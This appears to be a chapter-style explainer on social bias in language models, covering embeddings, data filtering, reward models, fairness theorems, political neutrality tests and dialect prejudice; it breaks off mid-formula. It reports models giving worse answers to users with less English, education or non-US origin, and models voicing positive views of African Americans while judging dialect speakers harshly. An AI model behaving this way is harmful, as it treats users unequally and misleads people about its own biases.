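A model that predicts words has to learn which words often occur together. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) showed that learning these patterns is enough to reproduce human prejudices. The study used word embeddings, a simpler technique than a language model, which represent each word as a list of 300 numbers. An algorithm chooses the numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists.

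Their measure adapts the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which people pair concepts, such as names and pleasant words, while researchers time them. Caliskan and colleagues replaced reaction time with the similarity between words. For gender and occupations, the first step is

association of a word = average similarity to male words − average similarity to female words

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The second step compares two groups of words:

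score = (average association in group 1 − average association in group 2) / standard deviation of all the associations

*Gender bias, social bias, and representation*, a study of Hollywood and Bollywood films, puts "pilot" and "architect" in one group and "nurse" and "librarian" in the other. Suppose the four words have associations of 0.15, 0.05, −0.15 and −0.05. The group averages are then 0.10 and −0.10, and dividing the difference between them by the standard deviation of 0.11 gives a score of about 1.8. A score of 0 would mean no difference between the groups, and the score can't exceed 2.

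Princeton CITP's blog post *Language necessarily contains human biases* reports that the embeddings reproduced every human bias tested. Flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words, and European-American names were closer than African-American ones. Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words. But the embeddings also contained accurate information. Across 50 occupations, an occupation's closeness to feminine words predicted the percentage of its US workers who were women.

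The algorithm cannot separate prejudices from facts, because both are patterns in how people use words. One reader commented under the post that even a text criticizing the association between men and programming would probably strengthen it, since it puts the same words together.

### Reporting bias

People rarely write down what everyone knows. They are more likely to mention that a banana is green than that it is yellow, so text misrepresents how common things are. Researchers call this reporting bias. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites Gordon and Van Durme (2013) for the finding that text favours extraordinary events over trivial ones.

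Earlier studies found that small models exaggerated this distortion, but *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) found that very large models overcame some of it when asked for the typical colour of an object.

Selective newspaper reporting about people may be harder for a model to correct for. Suppose 100 immigrants and 100 natives commit burglaries in a city, and newspapers mention the burglar's origin in 50 of the cases involving immigrants and 5 of those involving natives. A model trained on these reports would have ten times as many burglars identified as immigrants in its training data as burglars identified as natives. Every report is true, so removing falsehoods from the data would not correct the imbalance.

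Researchers can compare text about occupations with official statistics. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) searched Dolma, the training corpus of Ai2's first OLMo model, for 220 occupations and counted the male and female words in the same sentences. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words, and women's share was generally lower than in the US workforce. In British data, *Gender bias in machine learning* found 0.49 men for every woman among service and sales workers, but 0.81 in text about them. Some of the difference may come from text about the past, when fewer women had paid jobs.

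### Whose text gets in

The web contains much more text from some places than from others. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, a widely used corpus drawn from a 2019 copy of the web. In a sample of C4's pages, 51.3% were hosted in the United States. India hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%, though both have tens of millions of English speakers. These figures probably understate how much people in those countries write, since many websites use data centres abroad.

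Filters then remove more. To exclude obscene pages, C4's developers discarded every page containing any word on a blocklist. Dodge and colleagues found that only 31% of a sample of discarded pages were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages that a classifier labelled as African American English and 32% of those labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled as White-aligned English.

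The dialect figures are less certain than they look. Deas, Vente and colleagues (*Data Caricatures*, 2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to check C4 pages that the same classifier had assigned to their dialect. They found features of the dialect in fewer than half the pages, and in only 23% of those where the classifier was most confident. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names, so the 42% may partly reflect the blocklist removing junk.

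Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters that score pages for language, toxicity or quality. Thirteen were more likely to remove pages labelled as African American English, though this result relies on the same classifier. The classifier assigned at most 0.18% of documents to the dialect in the twelve corpora they examined, and 0.0009% in a collection restricted to educational pages. They suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters, because everyday conversation rarely appears on the web. Some of the text in the dialect that does appear there comes from companies imitating it in advertisements.

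Other groups may lose out in a similar way. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that quality filters trained on Wikipedia and similar text favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave models, including GPT-5.5, the same reasoning problems in standard American English and African American English. All the model families did worse in African American English. Much of the gap seems to come from what the models learned in training. Dialect spellings such as "buildin'" split into more tokens, which could also hurt performance, but when Elle made nine smaller models read the problems one character at a time, the gap widened in five and narrowed in four.

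### How a model can exaggerate its data

Suppose 70% of the nurses in the training text are women, and a model has learned this share exactly. It will write "she" for 70% of nurses if it draws each pronoun in proportion to its probability, and for all of them if it always picks the most likely one. Many systems operate between these two by setting a temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1.

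| How the software picks the pronoun | Nurses (70% women in the text) | Engineers (20% women in the text) |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to probability (T = 1) | 70% | 20% |
| T = 0.7 | 77% | 12% |
| T = 0.5 | 84% | 6% |
| Always the most likely | 100% | 0% |

*Share of "she" in the output, calculated for a choice between "she" and "he".*

Always picking the most likely word also produces the most correct guesses. It is right for 70% of the nurses, whereas picking words in proportion to their probability is right for 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. A test that counts only correct guesses therefore gives the exaggeration a higher score.

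*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites a 2017 study in which image-labelling models showed more gender bias than their training data. In language models, the effect can be much smaller than the table suggests. Thaler and colleagues found that the first OLMo model, before post-training, mentioned women only slightly less often than its training text did, and that changing the temperature made little difference. A story can show or avoid a person's gender at many points, so the gender it conveys doesn't depend on a single choice of pronoun.

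### Bias from feedback

Post-training can add biases or change existing ones. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then use its scores to train the assistant. The preference data may come from people or other models, and may not represent everyone who uses the assistant. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found little African American English in the public preference data used to train reward models.

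A reward model also inherits preferences from the language model it starts from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Two of them had been trained by the same developer on the same preferences. When they scored one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based model scored forms of "Freedom" highest, and the Gemma-based model scored forms of "Love" highest. More generally, the Llama-based models favoured words about achievement, while the Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships.

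When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Offsetting the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even that many didn't close a similar gap with models built on Qwen. They didn't test how the reward models scored descriptions of men and women. But the words resemble those that differed between male and female candidates in the study by Keita and colleagues, so an inherited preference of this kind could affect how an assistant portrays people.

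Reward models can also avoid some stereotypes and favour others. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, had reward models choose between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical continuations of a text. Leading models tended to favour anti-stereotypical continuations for race and religion but stereotypical ones for gender and occupation. These tendencies can cancel out in an average, making a model look neutral. Across 24 models, those that scored higher on a standard benchmark tended to avoid racial and religious stereotypes more, but not gender stereotypes.

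*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) followed the seven-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 through post-training. At each stage, the model wrote stories about people in 15 occupations without being told their gender. After the final stage, the odds that a character was a woman were 3.14 times as high as before post-training. If half the characters had been women before post-training, about 76% would be women afterwards.

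Post-training made women more common in the model's stories, raising their share above the US workforce figures in all but the most male-dominated occupations. But the model still associated some occupations with women and others with men, much as before.

### When the evidence is thin

Social bias and hallucination can have the same cause. When a model has little information about a particular person or thing, it relies on what is common. Bayes' rule shows how this works:

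odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × strength of the evidence

Suppose nine out of ten surgeons in the training text are men, so the odds are 9 to 1 that a surgeon is a man. If a story includes a detail that is three times as common in descriptions of female surgeons, the odds are still 3 to 1 that the surgeon is a man. If it instead includes "she", and that word is 1,000 times as common in descriptions of female surgeons, the odds are about 111 to 1 that the surgeon is a woman.

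A model can infer little from a person's name if it has rarely seen that name. Asked about an obscure Kenyan mathematician, it may give her a man's pronouns and an American university, because those are common among the mathematicians it has read about. Both errors would be hallucinations, and they are also social bias if such errors affect some groups more often than others. Knowledge overshadowing, which led one model to name a Canadian as a famous African researcher, has a similar effect even when the model has stored the rarer fact.

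Dodge and colleagues tested a model on questions whose text didn't contain the answer. In a typical question, an Arab woman was taking classes with a Jewish woman, and the model had to choose which of them was a bad driver. Across 294,000 questions about 15 ethnicities, Arabs were among the groups it treated most negatively and Jews among those it treated most positively. In C4, which the model had learned from, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in *New York Times* articles and absent in those from Al Jazeera, so the mix of such sources could affect the model's bias, but Dodge and colleagues didn't retrain the model to test this.

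### Unequal accuracy

Models are also less accurate about some countries than others. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) summarises two tests of this. On WorldBench, where models had to give economic statistics, they made many more errors about poorer countries. On TiEBe, they recalled events in the United States better than events in France or Brazil.

*ListQA* (2026), which asks models for lists of facts from Wikipedia, found that they did worst on African and Asian material. It attributes this to a lack of training text, but that can't be the whole explanation, because models did well on South American material even though an audit cited in the Portuguese paper found that South America supplied less than 0.2% of the data it examined. However, *ListQA* has few South American questions, and they may be easier.

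Supplying the missing evidence can remove most of the errors. In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025), every model checked statements from richer regions such as North America more accurately than statements from poorer ones. When given the right document, the models were more than 98% accurate. In practice, a search engine has to find that document first, which may be harder for a country with few web pages.

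Evidence is mixed on whether models hallucinate more in languages with less training text. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, tested five models in English, Danish, German and Icelandic and found that they did, especially in Icelandic. The smallest model hallucinated at least once in up to 60% of its answers. But *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025), which covered 30 languages, found no apparent relation between a language's presence online and its hallucination rate after adjusting for answer length.

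A model can have a low hallucination rate in a language and still serve its speakers poorly. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that one study found the lowest hallucination rates in languages such as Swahili and Yoruba, probably because models often replied "I don't know". Speakers of these languages would get fewer falsehoods but also fewer answers.

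Accuracy can also depend on who is asking. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested three leading models of the time, varying the user's English proficiency, education and country. The models gave worse answers to users with less English or education and to those from outside the United States. Missing knowledge can't explain this, because a model that answers a question correctly for one user has the information to answer it for another.

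### Could neutral data prevent it?

Before developers can make training data neutral, they have to decide what neutral means. Suppose 70% of the nurses in the text are women, compared with 85% in the workforce. Developers could rebalance the data by adding text about female nurses to match the workforce, or about male nurses to show men and women equally often. Matching the workforce also requires them to choose a country and a year.

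Equal numbers would be harmful for some subjects, since a model that learned that breast cancer is equally common in men and women would give bad medical advice. Princeton CITP's post argues more broadly that removing associations "necessarily harms meaning", and that developers should instead change how a system acts on what it has learned. Hal Daumé III, a computer scientist, objected in a comment that being male isn't part of the meaning of "doctor". His objection is persuasive for occupations, because a model can learn that most nurses are women without treating a particular nurse as a woman by default.

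Another approach is to add counterfactual copies of sentences, with the groups swapped. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) gives the example of adding "the woman programmed at her computer" to match "the guy programmed at his computer". This works well for invented people. But swapping the pronouns in a biography of Marie Curie would make a true text false, so a remedy for bias could add to hallucination. Leaving texts about real people unchanged would avoid this but preserve the imbalance among them. Thaler and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographical entries are about women.

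*Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment* (2025) warns that the copies may also have the side effect of linking gender to neutral phrases in the same sentences, such as "give us a call this afternoon".

Testing these methods properly means training a model from scratch, which is expensive. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) made this affordable by using a corpus of only 100 million words and small models similar to BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words. The study measured how often a model scored a stereotypical sentence higher than an anti-stereotypical one, counting 50% as unbiased, and also tested the model's grammar and basic knowledge.

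| Change to the training text | Effect on stereotypes | Effect on language tests |
|---|---|---|
| Add a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word | Clear reduction | Slower learning, then close to the original |
| Duplicate the same number of random sentences | Small reduction | Same drop as with swapped copies |
| Delete toxic sentences | Clear reduction | Slightly worse |
| Delete the same number of non-toxic sentences | Smaller reduction than deleting toxic ones | Same drop as deleting toxic ones |
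| Have another model rewrite toxic sentences | Small reduction | Slightly better |
| Have another model randomly swap references to gender and race | Larger reduction than swapped copies | Slightly better |

*Results of Trhlik and colleagues, compared with training on the original text.*

The comparisons with random sentences show that the content of the changes mattered, not just the size of the corpus. None of the methods eliminated bias, and Trhlik and colleagues don't claim that any could. They also found that existing models with better language scores tended to be more biased, with correlations of 0.83 among the small models and 0.75 among standard ones. This fits the view that models learn stereotypes along with the rest of language.

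These results may not carry over to chatbots, which are much larger and continue text instead of filling gaps. The tests are also only in English, and scores on such tests correlate weakly with how a model treats people in practical tasks.

Deleting toxic text could reduce one bias while making another worse. Most of the filters that Deas and colleagues tested, including those for toxicity, were more likely to remove text labelled as African American English. A model trained on text filtered this way might produce fewer stereotypes but interpret this dialect less accurately, and a test for stereotypes would show only the improvement.

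Balanced text doesn't guarantee balanced output either. The first stage of Olmo 3's post-training used about 2.1 million example conversations. Gadhia and colleagues found that female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% in these examples, and that most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men. Yet this stage more than doubled the odds that the model would make a character a woman.

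## Can one model meet every standard of fairness?

Even with ideal training text, developers would have to decide what counts as treating groups fairly. An employer who uses a model to select applicants may want those selected from each group to be equally likely to be qualified. Applicants may care more that equally qualified people have the same chance of selection in every group. A model usually can't meet both standards.

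### Why the standards conflict

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 600 in the first group and 300 in the second are qualified. A tool selects 80% of the qualified people in each group, and 80% of the people it selects from each group are qualified.

In the first group, the tool selects 480 qualified people, who make up 80% of its 600 selections. The other 120 are unqualified, and they are 30% of the group's 400 unqualified applicants. In the second group, the tool selects 240 qualified people and 60 unqualified ones. Those 60 are 8.6% of the group's 700 unqualified applicants. An unqualified applicant is therefore 3.5 times as likely to be selected in the first group as in the second.

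The same steps work for any numbers. Let p be the share of a group of N people who are qualified, r the share of those whom the tool finds, and v the share of its selections who are qualified. The tool finds Npr qualified people, so it makes Npr/v selections, of which Npr(1 − v)/v are wrong. Dividing by the N(1 − p) unqualified people gives

share of unqualified people selected = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × r

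This identity is central to *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017). If r and v are the same in both groups but p differs, the share of unqualified people selected must differ too. When p differs, a tool can make any two of the three measures equal across the groups, but not all three.

| Measures kept equal | Qualified people found | Selected people who are qualified | Unqualified people selected |
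|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 30% / 8.6% |
| First and third | 80% / 80% | 93.3% / 80% | 8.6% / 8.6% |
| Second and third | 22.9% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 8.6% / 8.6% |

*First group / second group, calculated from the identity.*

None of these tools selects the same share of each group, which is another common standard, called statistical parity.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. Its first fairness condition is calibration within each group, so that 70% of the people with a score of 70% are qualified in both groups. The other two conditions are that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and that unqualified people do too.

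Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its share of qualified people. If qualified people have an average score of y and unqualified people an average of x, the example gives

0.6y + 0.4x = 0.6

0.3y + 0.7x = 0.3

The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, so the tool must predict perfectly. If both groups had the same share of qualified people (the same base rate), the two equations would be identical and would have many solutions. One is to give everybody the same score, which is fair by all three standards but useless for choosing between applicants. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a tool can meet all three standards only when base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The result holds for both human judges and algorithms.

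Tools that only answer yes or no can avoid the conflict in one more way. If a tool never selects an unqualified person, v is 1 and the identity gives a false positive rate of 0 for both groups, even if the tool misses some qualified people.

### How large the conflict is

The conflict shrinks as predictions improve. If 99% of the selections in the example were right, the tool would select 1.2% of the unqualified people in the first group and 0.3% in the second. The first rate would still be 3.5 times the second, but few people would be affected.

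American courts use a tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the White ones reoffended within two years. At these rates, if a tool's high-risk ratings were equally accurate for both groups and it identified the same share of reoffenders in each, it would still rate as high risk 1.6 times as large a share of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as of the White ones. The actual ratio was higher because COMPAS identified a larger share of Black reoffenders than of White ones.

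The base rates in the identity come from records that may be biased. Recidivism data usually count arrests. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, its recorded rate will be too high, and a tool calibrated to those records will repeat the error.

Which group the tool's mistakes harm depends on how the tool is used. In the hiring example, unqualified people in the first group gain from the mistakes. If the same tool added 12 months to the prison sentence of everyone it selected, people in the first group who would not have reoffended would serve 2.6 months more on average than similar people in the second.

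Tests that use matched résumés, like those of Keita and colleagues, avoid the conflict because the groups have identical qualifications. A model that passes such a test by ignoring names may still make unequal errors among real applicants, whose qualifications can differ between groups.

### Models with no fixed purpose

COMPAS has one task, and people can check its predictions, but a chatbot may rank applicants for one user and write a story for the next. The story has no correct answer and no base rate, so the theorems don't apply to it. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that fairness is nevertheless harder for such models, and that they can't be guaranteed to meet even one demanding standard across all their uses.

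One simple standard of fairness is that a model should not know which group a person belongs to. This standard is weak even for ordinary tools. When married couples noticed that Apple's credit card gave wives much lower limits than their husbands, the bank behind it replied that it did not base decisions on gender. Language models can hardly meet the standard, because information about groups appears throughout their training text. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Alice, who grew up in Portugal and so had an easy time on a trip to South America. Without "Portugal", the sentence no longer suggests that Alice could speak the language in Brazil. Models can also guess an author's age, location and gender from ordinary posts.

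A second difficulty is that the same information is harmful in one use and necessary in another. A lender should usually ignore an applicant's gender, while a doctor may need to know whether a patient could be pregnant. Removing gender from the model would help with the loan decision but make the medical advice worse.

The number of groups also grows quickly when characteristics are combined. Two genders, six racial groups, five age bands and eight religions make 480 combinations. If 1,000 people apply for a job, that leaves about two people per combination, too few to measure an error rate. A different use may require other groups, and a model that is fair in one country may not be fair in another with a different population.

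Finally, models that are each fair on their own can be unfair when combined. Suppose two models each approve half the men and half the women, and an applicant needs both approvals. If they approve the same half of the men but opposite halves of the women, half the men will succeed and none of the women will. Many AI products combine several models this way, for instance one that rewrites a request and another that draws the picture.

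These are good reasons to distrust a general claim that a model is fair, but they don't prove that fairness is impossible, despite the paper's title. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their argument mathematically, that new definitions of fairness might avoid the problems, and that they have not measured how far a model could meet the existing ones. As with the proofs about hallucination, a model can fail in some possible uses and still do well in the ones that matter most.

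A company that screens applicants with a chatbot has a fixed task, a known set of applicants and a legal standard to meet, so it can test the model for that purpose. Anthis and colleagues recommend such tests. They also suggest that a capable model might eventually follow an instruction to apply whichever fairness standard suits the context, although it could repeat its own blind spots.

### When equal treatment gives a wrong answer

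Many tests of bias check whether a model's answer changes when only the group changes, on the assumption that it shouldn't. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) found that 32 of 37 existing fairness tests made this assumption. But the correct answer sometimes depends on the group. Under US law, for example, only men can be drafted. Claude was also wrong when it told the researchers that military fitness requirements were the same for men and women.

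Wang and colleagues wrote eight tests with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In half the questions, the right answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half it doesn't. One legal question concerns a shop that bans all headwear. The shop may refuse to let an employee wear a baseball cap, but it may have to accept a hijab, because US law protects religious practice. The tests produce two scores:

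difference awareness = A / 1,000

contextual awareness = A / (A + F)

Here A is the number of right answers to the 1,000 questions where groups differ, and F is the number of times the model wrongly picks out a group in the other 1,000. If A is 700 and F is 300, difference awareness and contextual awareness are both 0.70. If an instruction to treat everyone equally reduced A to 400 and F to 50, contextual awareness would rise to 0.89, but difference awareness would fall to 0.40.

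Two of the ten models, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on popular older fairness tests but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling models to be unbiased lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. One model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but when asked to be fair, it said that neither men nor women were. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised difference awareness but also led to more false distinctions.

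The results are most convincing for the four tests based on facts, since the other four depend on values. One set of questions is about which groups deserve extra effort to increase their numbers in an occupation, and someone who opposes affirmative action would reject any answer that names a group. A model instructed to ignore groups loses points on those questions if it complies. The models also date from 2024, and half of the tests are specific to the United States.

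Google's Gemini showed the same problem in pictures. In February 2024, it drew people of various races and both sexes even when users asked for historical soldiers and politicians who had almost all been White men, and the results included racially diverse Nazis. Variety is reasonable when a user asks for a picture of a doctor, because the request leaves race and gender open, but it makes a picture of a historical scene false. Outsiders could not tell how the system had produced the images, so they could not say which part needed correcting.

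Developers therefore have to teach a model when a difference between groups is relevant. Retrieval can help with factual questions by supplying the law or the statistic, but someone has to choose the answers to questions of value.

### Is there a neutral political position?

Social bias also covers how a model treats viewpoints, where people often dispute even the idea of a correct answer. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no neutral point exists, because a moderate view between left and right is itself a political position and saying nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. The ideal of neutrality also rests on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares. A model that is neutral on average could still give a particular user a biased answer, because its answers vary at random.

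This argument rules out perfect neutrality, but some answers are clearly more partisan than others. Fisher and colleagues accept this, and borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They describe eight ways to approximate neutrality.

| Approximation | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user gets no help |
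| Avoidance | The model gives related facts without answering | The reply may confuse the user or hint at a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | The model takes a side and says so | The answer may still sway the user |
| Uniform neutrality | The model answers all users alike | It ignores what a particular user wants |
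| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's views | It may reinforce them |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's leanings | The leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among models with different leanings | Most models lean the same way |

*Summarised from Fisher and colleagues.*

Some of these exclude each other. A model can't give everyone the same answer and also mirror the views of users who disagree.

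Presenting both sides also suits some questions better than others. Fisher and colleagues wanted models to answer questions about universal human rights directly, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers. They did want several viewpoints on contested political questions. GPT-4o gave them in 99.3% of its answers, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21%. GPT-4o also classified the answers, including its own, and human annotators agreed with its labels only 75% of the time.

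### Truthfulness and political lean

Most studies find that chatbots lean left. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of eight models scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). The eighth, Grok, leaned slightly right, but not by a statistically significant amount. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared models' opinions with the positions of German parties and found that larger models leaned further left.

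One possible cause is training for truthfulness. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models of three sizes on four collections of true and false statements, such as statements about science or based on Wikipedia. The models scored 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics. The left-leaning statements had higher average scores in 11 of the 12 combinations of size and collection, and the gap usually grew with model size.

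The models favoured left-leaning statements on climate, energy and labour unions, but right-leaning ones on taxes and the death penalty. Factual accuracy might explain the preference on climate, but it is harder to see how facts would settle whether unions are good. So the experiment doesn't show that left-leaning statements are more often true.

Fulay and colleagues tested two other explanations for the lean. The first was that political content in the training facts caused it. At most about 2% of any collection was political, and the lean remained after they removed the political examples they found. The second was that the style of the statements caused it, for example if words such as "not" were more common in both false and right-leaning statements. To check this, they trained a very simple model that uses only short runs of words. It showed a similar lean on one collection, which other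 language models had written, but its results on the other three had no clear relation to those of the larger models.

Other explanations are possible. The models may have learned in pretraining to associate scientific language with the left, and then applied this association when they learned to reward facts. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, and may have made one side's more persuasive. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues more generally that models trained to follow human values inevitably lean left. Any such explanation also has to account for why Fulay's models leaned right on some topics.

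### Measuring even-handedness

Political pressure has given companies another reason to measure neutrality. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's publication of its test to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI".

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, some neutral and some emotionally charged. It scores five faults: stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, escalating the user's emotional language, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI found little bias on neutral prompts and moderate bias on charged ones, and GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than earlier models.

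OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses showed signs of political bias. The estimate covers all responses, including recipes and computer code. If one in a hundred responses were about politics, up to 1% of the political responses could be biased.

Anthropic's test gives a model pairs of opposite requests, such as arguing for and against the same policy. Another model judges whether the two replies are equally helpful and thorough. The test scores refusals and hedging separately, because a model that refused both requests would still treat them equally. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which introduced the method, reported scores of about 95% for the two Claude models it tested. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

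In October 2026, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, could not find how many prompt pairs or which judge Anthropic had used. Its article *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) describes the site's own test of Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, in which a judge from another company rated them even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. These results support a high score but can't confirm 99%, because a model with a true rate of 92% would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 36.

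The score also depends on the judge and the language. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, used as a second judge, disagreed with Claude most when grading Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted pairs of replies in which one sounded neutral but did not do what the user asked. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applied Anthropic's criteria in several languages and found that a model's neutrality changed with the language of the prompt.

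*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) uses people's judgments instead of a model's, and counts a response as neutral if both sides approve of it equally. By this standard, the usual responses of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal. Grok's did not, but they won much less approval than they could have. A model can do well on Anthropic's test and still lean by this standard, because helping each side equally when asked doesn't ensure that both sides will accept its default answers. Responses designed for balance lost less than 10% of the approval that one-sided responses won from their own side. Even so, average approval on either side rarely exceeded 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1.

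## Why does bias survive attempts to remove it?

Once developers have chosen a standard of fairness, they still have to make a model meet it. One approach is to find where the model represents gender or race and delete that information, which is difficult because the model can often infer it from other clues.

### Deleting gender from word vectors

Researchers first tried this on word embeddings. The differences between the lists of numbers for "he" and "she", and for similar pairs, point in roughly the same direction. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed removing this gender direction from other words. If v is a word's list of numbers and u is the gender direction, scaled to a length of 1, the new list is

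v − (v · u)u

The product v · u measures how far the word leans towards one gender. After the change it is 0.

In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg found that this leaves much of the bias in place. As Chand, Baca and Ferrara explain in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025), words with similar gender associations still form clusters after the gender direction is removed. Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the first was the gender direction. "Nurse" might be (−0.5, 0.8), "receptionist" (−0.4, 0.7), "engineer" (0.4, −0.6) and "mechanic" (0.5, −0.7). Setting the first number to 0 leaves 0.8 and 0.7 for one pair and −0.6 and −0.7 for the other. A program can still use the original female leaning of "nurse" to infer that "receptionist" leaned female too.

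Removing names and pronouns from a résumé has the same weakness, because a hobby, a college or a way of writing can also indicate a person's group. Even weak clues can be strong evidence when combined. If six independent details are each twice as common among women as among men, and half the applicants are women, the odds that someone with all six is a woman are 2⁶, or 64 to 1.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested one such clue by adding a line about belonging to a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. Models favoured candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over otherwise identical candidates from Georgetown and Emory. An employer could also hide the college, but may have good reasons to want to know it.

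### Judging people by their dialect

Dialect is a clue that people can't easily remove from their writing. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave twelve models texts in African American English and standard American English. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". The prompts never mentioned race. The researchers measured which adjectives and jobs each model associated with the writer.

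The adjectives came from a series of studies of Americans' racial stereotypes that began in 1933. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly to the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the five strongest stereotypes about African Americans in the 1933 and 1951 studies. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also gave only negative associations with the dialect, but when the researchers asked about African Americans directly, both gave only positive associations, more favourable than those in any of the human studies.

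The models linked the dialect to jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and were least likely to link it to psychologist, professor or economist. In hypothetical murder cases, they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in the dialect. Tests with Appalachian English and misspelt text suggested that a general dislike of non-standard English could only partly explain these results. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports a related prejudice in German.

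Hofmann and colleagues tested models that are now old, and nobody was hired or sentenced based on the models' answers. The result still matters because asking the models directly about a group would not have revealed the bias.

### Implicit bias

Researchers call a model's bias implicit when it appears in the model's associations or decisions but the model rejects the stereotype when asked directly. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On an older bias test, GPT-4 had correctly answered 98% of the ambiguous questions by responding that it lacked the information.

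Their association test gives a model a list of words and asks it to write one of two names or labels after each. For the names Julia and Ben and a list of wedding and office words, the score is

score = share of wedding words given to Julia + share of office words given to Ben − 1

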